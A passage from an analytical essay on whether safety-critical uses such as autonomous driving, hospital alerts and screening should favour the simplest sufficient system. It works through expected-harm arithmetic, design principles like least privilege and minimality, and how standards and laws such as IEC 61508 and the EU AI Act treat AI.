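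Rule-based planners have also improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a new one that beat PDM-Closed by 5.34 points on hard scenes that researchers had chosen because PDM-Closed failed on them. The new planner did better mainly because it can change lanes and replan. Some of the failures that people attribute to rules in general were therefore gaps in PDM-Closed's rules.

All these nuPlan scores assume a perfect map and perfect knowledge of where the other cars are. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests simple planners without that advantage. It starts with UniAD, a neural network that drives from camera images, keeps the part that detects cars and roads, and replaces the planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. None of the sixteen could have driven without that detection network, but nine drove better than the original UniAD. The best scored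 41.8 out of 100 to UniAD's 32.0, and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD. However, it did no better than UniAD when another car steered straight at it, and the best fully learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

Driverless taxis also depend on learned perception. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used the company's own data to compare its driverless taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles, through January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. That is too few miles to conclude much about deaths. US roads have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/r formula a fleet would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that it does better. The results show that a fleet with learned perception can have far fewer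 injuries than human drivers, but not how much of the reduction is due to deep learning, because Waymo's cars combine neural networks with laser sensors, radar and other software.

### When rules go stale

A reasonable rule can do harm in a situation its designers did not foresee. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, for which the planned response was to pull over, so the taxi started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

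Hospitals have long used software with simple rules to check drug orders, for example against a list of drug pairs that can interact. Each rule is easy to read and check on its own, but the alerts add up. A patient on ten drugs has 45 pairs. If 2% of all pairs are on the list, that patient's orders will trigger about one alert on average, even if the doctor already knows about the risk.

Doctors respond by overriding many of the alerts. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient clinics, found that doctors overrode about half, and had reviewers judge a sample of the overrides. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts about equally often (77% and 78%), but the reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides they judged and only 12% of the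 kidney-function overrides.

Rules can also stop working without anyone noticing. One hospital in Boston had an alert that reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the gland. When someone changed the drug's internal code in another system, the alert stopped recognising the drug. Wright and colleagues reported in 2016 that nobody noticed for more than three years. Reading the rule would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the data that reached it. The researchers also surveyed the doctors in charge of such systems at other hospitals. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year.

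### What five points of sensitivity cost

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 (1%) are ill. A complex model detects 90% of the ill people and a simple one detects 85%, with the same number of false alarms. The simple model then misses 50 more ill people a year.

The complex model may also have a hidden fault, such as a failure on images from a new scanner. If the fault occurs, the programme misses another 500 people that year. Let *p* be the yearly chance of such a fault in the complex model and *q* the chance of an equally bad one in the simple model. The simple model misses fewer people on average only if

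50 + 500q < 500p, which means p − q > 50/500 = 10 percentage points.

In other words, the simple model has to prevent more than one such disaster every ten years. The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Reduction in the yearly chance of a fault that the simple model must achieve |
|---|---|
| As above | 10 points |
| The simple model loses only 1 point of sensitivity | 2 points |
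| The fault lasts three years before anyone notices | 3.3 points |
| Staff find the fault within a month | impossible, because the fault costs only about 42 cases |

The last row may matter most in practice. A hospital that checks its model's results every month limits the damage from a hidden fault, so it can rarely justify a permanent loss of five points. The amiodarone case shows that *q* is not zero. Only the difference between the two chances matters, and both are hard to estimate for a new system.

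Someone also has to decide what counts as a missed case. Per 100,000 women, screening with AI in MASAI found about 143 more cancers and led to about 21 fewer interval cancers. If giving up the AI means missing 143 more cases a year, it has to make a fault that misses 500 cases about 29 percentage points less likely to be worthwhile. If it means missing 21 more, about 4 points are enough. Both thresholds would be higher under MASAI's design, because a radiologist still reads every scan and would catch some of the cancers the software missed, so the fault would miss fewer than 500.

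### Labour, computing and upkeep

The threshold also depends on running costs. Suppose the simple model is £200,000 a year cheaper to run, and the health service can prevent one missed case elsewhere for £20,000. The savings would prevent 10 missed cases, so choosing the simple model would result in a net 40 more missed cases, and the threshold would fall from 10 points to 8. If the simple model were £200,000 a year more expensive, the threshold would rise to 12.

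The simple method sometimes takes more work. In breast screening, the alternative to AI is a second radiologist. Two readings each for 100,000 women a year come to 200,000. If AI cuts that number by 44%, it saves 88,000 readings, or nearly 1,500 hours of specialist work at an assumed one minute per reading.

Simple methods can need more or less computing than neural networks. The EBM in the cardiovascular survey ran thousands of times faster than the foundation model. In weather forecasting, however, Wessel and colleagues note that an AI model can produce a new forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while the physical model needs a supercomputer. In the tests by Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Closed took 91 milliseconds to plan and the learned PlanCNN took 43, because simulating 15 paths takes more computing than one pass through a small network. These figures exclude training.

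The upkeep of a rule-based system depends on how many rules it has and how fast the things they describe change. In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the right parts. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to change 40% to 50% of them every year as new products came out. A scoring table for acute illness needs far less upkeep because it has only a few lines and the human body doesn't change from year to year. A neural network avoids most of this rewriting, but a hospital that changes scanners still has to collect new labelled images, test the model again and perhaps retrain it.

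## Should the least capable sufficient system be the rule?

A health service that accepts more missed cases to avoid a neural network is following a version of the general rule that each task should go to the simplest and narrowest system that meets its requirements. Engineers have proposed such rules for shared computers, chemical plants, the web and advanced AI. Because the rules were responses to different dangers, they don't all limit the same thing.

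### Where the idea comes from

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. People notice most bugs because something stops working, but a hole that lets one user read another's files causes no trouble in normal use. Finding it requires inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there is little code. Another principle, least privilege, is to give each program only the access it needs, so a program that prints files should not be able to delete them.

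The safety engineer Squair (2018), in *AI and safety*, calls economy of mechanism as good a justification as he knows for keeping safety functions small and simple. Faults in a safety function can stay hidden because the function, such as an emergency brake, may go unused for years.

Trevor Kletz, a chemist who worked on safety at the British company ICI, made a related argument about chemical plants. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people after tonnes of hot, flammable liquid escaped. Companies usually controlled such hazards with alarms, valves and procedures, all of which can fail. Kletz preferred to remove the hazard by storing less of the dangerous material, replacing it with a safer one, or running the process at a lower temperature and pressure. He called this inherently safer design. A hospital equivalent would be a drug pump whose motor can't turn fast enough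 to deliver an overdose.

The rule of least power, which Tim Berners-Lee and Noah Mendelsohn wrote for the web standards body W3C in 2006, tells web authors to use the least powerful computer language that suits the purpose. It is meant to let other people reuse the information and has little to do with preventing injury. Any program can extract tomorrow's temperatures from a plain table on a web page, but if the page instead contains a program that draws a chart, another program may have to run it to find them. No method can work out in advance what every program in a sufficiently powerful language will do.

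For advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this rule is the principle of minimality, or "least everything". Arbital's *Minimality principle* applies it to the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle problems in every field, on the assumption that each small increase in its power makes it slightly more dangerous. Under this principle, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later AGIs from destroying the world. This is the plan that requires the least dangerous reasoning from the AGI, even if another plan involves fewer risky-looking actions. For example, designers might restrict routine strategy searches to one field, such as chemistry. Searches across all fields would be rare, visible to the programmers, and allowed only with their permission.

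Using the least capable sufficient system limits dangerous reasoning, but that system may still be very capable if the task is hard enough. For example, a system that can stop every later AGI would need enormous abilities.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs a single general agent. He argues that many separate AI services, each with its own task, could together provide the same abilities, including the ability to develop new services. This would reduce the danger that one powerful agent pursues goals of its own, though he expects the services to bring ample risks too, such as misuse by people. Drexler limits each system's task but not its knowledge. For example, a service that only translates may still need to know a great deal about the world to translate well.

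### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin makes two proposals about predictions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. The stronger one would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if there is an interpretable model "with the same level of performance". The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable modelling methods, so that buyers could judge whether the extra accuracy is worth having.

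Both proposals are meant to change what companies gain from secrecy. Rudin writes that a prisoner may serve years too long because someone mistyped an entry in a complicated risk score, while the company selling the score loses nothing. Under the ban, selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. Companies would earn less from licences, so Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models and then releasing them to the public.

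One of Rudin's examples is from the 2018 California wildfires. Google was showing air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter, a company whose machine-learning model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerously bad. The US Environmental Protection Agency already had a free, well-tested index that would have given a reliable answer. Rudin thinks BreezoMeter might never have developed its model if it had been required to publish it. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from work that would benefit society.

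Rudin's ban is much weaker than a rule in favour of the least capable sufficient system. It applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well, so a hospital would never have to accept a less accurate model. Its effect would depend on what counts as equal performance. On a literal reading, the foundation model TabICL would be exempt because its AUROC was 0.0006 higher than the EBM's in the cardiovascular survey with all the inputs. Regulators would need to fix a margin in advance, such as the 0.005 that Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose for that study.

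They would also have to decide who looks for the interpretable model. A seller could make little effort and still truthfully report that it found nothing good enough. The duty to report has the same weakness, because the seller builds the model that its own product has to beat. Rudin expects fear of criticism to keep sellers careful, but critics took a year to show that a logistic regression could match the neural network at forecasting aftershocks, and they had access to the data. A buyer would be safer if an independent team built the interpretable model from the same training records and tested both models on new records.

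### What standards and laws ask for

The most direct official preference for simplicity is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million.

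The software part of the 2010 edition rates AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) lists the reasons, which include the need for simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. A developer can still use such a technique, but must write down why and get the safety assessor to agree.

The rating may also cover less than people often assume. Sovrano and Masetti read it as applying to AI in general, but *AI at work* (2021) describes the table entry as covering AI for error correction, meaning software that uses AI to correct its own faults, which is different from a network that reads a sensor. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, quotes another part of the standard, according to which AI may efficiently support supervision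 in a separate channel.

A third edition is nearly finished. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. A draft in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* replaces the single label "AI" with classes of software technology. These come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety equipment:

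- Class I is technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but other known methods can make up the difference.
- Class III is technology for which nobody has identified sufficient methods.

The draft applies unchanged to Class I software. Class II software must also meet a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and the draft makes no such provision for Class III. A neural network's class therefore depends on whether people know how to check it for its particular job, and its size matters only indirectly. The new specification isn't finished. Comments on its third part closed in April 2026, when ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* was still a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part, which will also cover designs in which a safety function without AI protects a system that uses AI.

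The 2024 report combines these classes with a scale for how AI is used. The highest level is for AI that can make automatic decisions inside a safety function, and the lowest is for AI that engineers have isolated so that it can't affect safety. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* objects that this scale ignores the actual risk of the whole system. The same AI function would get the same level whether the machine could bruise a finger or kill someone.

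Kletz's idea still appears in the report's order of measures for reducing risk. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A safety function that uses AI is a protective device, so an engineer should first ask whether a change to the machine would make it unnecessary.

Railway software has a standard of its own, EN 50716. Critical Software's *AI in railway software* reads it as prohibiting AI in the software architecture at every SIL. That is probably too strong. CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment from April 2026, refers to the entries in the relevant table as recommendations, and discusses what developers would have to do if machine learning carried out a function with a SIL. It adds no new requirements. It does list four problems that current techniques may be unable to solve:

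1. The training data must cover nearly every situation that will occur.
2. Nobody can tell how much of the trained software a test has covered.
3. Developers have to show that the software learned the right function, including for cases that nobody specified.
4. The software may rely on correlations without causes, and small deliberate changes to its inputs may fool it.

The draft also states that the table does not directly apply to tools that produce source code. An AI system could therefore write the program for a signal box if the program itself met the standard.

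Car makers have had more freedom because ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road vehicles, did not mention AI. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended different requirements for functions that engineers can specify precisely and those they can't. It would have allowed machine learning only in individual components, not in a single network that runs from camera to steering wheel. ISO is now writing requirements for AI in cars, and registered the project for its *Road Vehicles* in October 2026.

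European aviation has moved towards evidence about each system. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a summary for the UN's aviation body, EASA grades AI by its authority. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI makes automatic decisions under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention.

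Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

Two voluntary documents address whether AI is needed at all. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations consider viable non-AI alternatives when they manage risk. France's 2024 specification for frugal AI, AFNOR Spec 2314, goes further by counting a service as frugal only if its developer has shown that AI was necessary and that no solution using fewer resources would meet the same need. Its purpose is to save energy and materials, so a model that was easy to interpret but needed a great deal of computing power would do badly.

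The EU AI Act does not require the simplest system. For high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending, it requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. It gives simple software an indirect advantage by excluding systems that only carry out rules written by people. A table like NEWS2 is therefore probably outside the Act, but it might be covered if an algorithm had learned its points from patient records. The Act came into force in August 2024, with most duties for high-risk systems due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices.

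| Text | Legal force | Does it prefer simplicity? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | voluntary, unless a regulator or contract requires it | yes, from SIL 2 upwards |
| ISO/IEC technical report (2024) | guidance | no, it classifies AI by how well people can check it |
| EN 50716 | voluntary in itself, but can help show compliance with EU railway law | yes, for software that runs safety functions |
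| EASA specifications | proposed in 2025 | no, they ask for evidence |
| NIST framework | voluntary | partly, since users should consider non-AI options |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | voluntary | yes, if the simpler option uses fewer resources |
| EU AI Act | binding law | no, it asks for evidence |

### Two versions of the rule

The principle can mean two things. Let H(s) be the expected harm from a system *s*, and T the most harm a regulator will tolerate.

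- **Threshold rule:** choose the simplest system with H(s) ≤ T.
- **Least-harm rule:** choose the system with the smallest H(s).

Suppose a hospital wants software to warn of emergencies on its wards, and the limit is 100 missed emergencies a year. Each system misses some patients routinely. Each may also develop a hidden fault, which causes 200 further misses before anyone notices. The expected total is the routine misses plus 200 times the number of hidden faults per year:

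| System | Routine misses per year | Hidden faults per year | Expected misses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring table | 90 | 0.01 | 92 |
| EBM | 80 | 0.02 | 84 |
| Neural network | 60 | 0.05 | 70 |

All three systems meet the limit. The threshold rule selects the scoring table, and the least-harm rule selects the network, which would miss 22 fewer emergencies a year. A stricter limit of 85 would rule out the scoring table, so the threshold rule would select the EBM. At a limit of 75, both rules would select the network.

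At a limit of 65, the threshold rule selects no system, and the hospital has to manage without software. If its staff would then miss 110 emergencies a year, the strictest limit leads to the worst result. A sensible limit therefore depends on what will happen if no system passes.

The least-harm rule can also select the simplest system. If a hidden fault caused 2,000 misses instead of 200, the expected totals would be 110 for the scoring table, 120 for the EBM and 160 for the network. The minimality principle is based on roughly this situation, in which a single failure might be final. The two rules are therefore more likely to select the same system when a hidden fault can do more damage.

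With the original figures, choosing the scoring table leads to 22 more missed emergencies a year. The hospital could still have good reasons for accepting that. The estimates may leave out something of value, such as a patient's ability to contest a decision. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst years are. The network would miss 60 emergencies in most years but 260 in a year with a fault. The hospital may also not trust the estimate of 0.05 faults a year. If the true figure is above 0.12, the EBM does less harm than the network.

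### Who sets the limit?

Whoever sets the limit can decide which system is chosen. In the example, a company that sells neural networks would argue for a limit of 75, and a manager who wants the cheapest system would argue for 100. The regulator or hospital should at least set the limit before anyone sees the test results.

Safety engineers already have standard ways to set a limit. Two that ISO/IEC lists would lead to different choices here. GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no worse overall than the existing one. Without software, the hospital's staff miss 110 emergencies, so all three systems pass and the hospital may choose the simplest.

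ALARP, which is common in Britain, requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The hospital must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the network costs £220,000 a year more than the scoring table, catching each of the 22 emergencies costs £10,000. Few regulators would call that disproportionate when a life may be at stake, so the hospital would have to buy the network. ALARP is therefore close to the least-harm rule with costs included, whereas GAMAB allows the threshold rule.

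### Simple, narrow or verifiable?

A rule that favours "the least capable system" leaves unclear which property a designer should minimise. In the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, for example, neural networks replaced a classical table hundreds of times their size, and researchers proved that the networks met some requirements. Designers would choose the table if they were avoiding neural networks, but the networks if they were minimising program size. If they considered only what had been proved, their choice would depend on the requirement.

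The danger that worries the designer is a better guide than always choosing the least capable sufficient system. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about security holes that nobody notices, which are a reason to use code that people can inspect or verify. Drexler worried about systems that act outside their task, and narrow permissions do more to prevent that than a readable formula does. For example, a hospital can prevent a language model that drafts discharge letters from ordering drugs by giving it no connection to the pharmacy, even though the model is neither small nor readable.

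Proof is also unavailable for some tasks, however simple the system. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* distinguishes functions that engineers can specify precisely from those they can't. A regulator can reasonably insist on a verifiable method when a precise specification exists. Pedestrian recognition has no such specification, and demanding proof would rule out every candidate, so the regulator has to rely on tests and on limits to what the system may do.

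### Complexity that moves elsewhere

A simple component can leave a complicated job for the people around it. Similarly, a smaller tank makes a chemical plant safer because it holds less that can leak, but it needs more frequent deliveries by lorry, which may make the roads more dangerous.

Rudin assumed one error per 100 entries on COMPAS forms. At that rate, a nurse who fills in the seven lines of NEWS2 by hand would make at least one error on about 7% of charts. A neural network that reads the same values directly from the monitors avoids these errors, though a loose sensor can still give it wrong values. The number of manual entries matters more here than the complexity of the model.

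Deferring hard cases has a similar effect. In the study of donated kidneys, using the readable rules for fewer cases would have reduced the loss of accuracy but left reviewers with three times as many cases to decide. A fair comparison would include the reviewers' mistakes and the time taken away from other patients.

Safety standards only partly cover human factors. According to BSI, the draft of IEC 61508 accepts that a person can form part of a safety system but does not treat these factors in detail. An assessor who looks only at the software could approve a design that looks simple but is exhausting to work with.

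Adding a complex component also creates work for the people who maintain the system. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) warns that AI makes the whole system more complex, which can make it less reliable, especially when someone has to modify it later. Engineers then have to keep track of the training data and the model as well as the code. The hospital should therefore compare how much work each design would require, including the work of maintenance staff.

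### Who has to prove what?

The IET explains that British authorities expect developers to show, where necessary, that a system is safe, whatever technology it uses. Developers normally do this by following established standards. Where no standard fits, they have to argue from first principles, and the IET recommends caution if the consequences could be severe and the risks are uncertain.

In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that machine learning needs this second route because the traditional approach, which prescribes a fixed set of measures for each SIL, hardly works for AI. They propose assurance cases, in which the developer argues step by step that the system is safe for a particular use and supports each step with evidence. The developer then carries the burden of proof but isn't confined to simple methods.

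The ward example shows how heavy that burden might be. The network stays within the limit of 100 missed emergencies if it has at most 0.2 hidden faults a year (60 + 200 × 0.2 = 100). By the 3/r formula, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 15 years without a fault. Ten hospitals could collect 15 years of experience in 18 months by running the network in the background without acting on its predictions. If the true rate is 0.05 faults a year, the chance of seeing no fault in those 15 years is only about 47%, so even a good network might need a longer test. The calculation also assumes that faults at different hospitals are independent, which they wouldn't be if all ten bought the same new monitors.

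If the network is as good as its developers think, delaying it for a test that takes 15 hospital-years would lead to 330 more missed emergencies, because hospitals would use the scoring table in the meantime. If the network has 0.5 hidden faults a year, it would miss 160 emergencies a year, and using it immediately would lead to 1,020 more missed emergencies than using the scoring table over the same period. The test is therefore worth the delay if the chance that the network is this faulty is above about 24%. That threshold would be higher if staff noticed the faults and withdrew the network early.

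The burden of proof should therefore depend on how much evidence is missing, and complexity increases it mainly by making evidence harder to get. A computer can check all 12,000 combinations in a NEWS2 chart almost instantly, which no one can do for a large network. But that check would not reveal that another system had started sending the wrong codes, as happened with the amiodarone alert in Boston. So a hospital that tests a network in the background for 18 months should also monitor its scoring table after installation, at a much lower cost.

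Sellers should do most of the work of proving a complex system safe. They know how they built it and will profit if a hospital buys it, while patients bear most of the harm from a hidden fault. Sellers can reduce this work by including a simple, verified backup. If the backup can always take over in time, the safety proof doesn't have to cover the complex controller.
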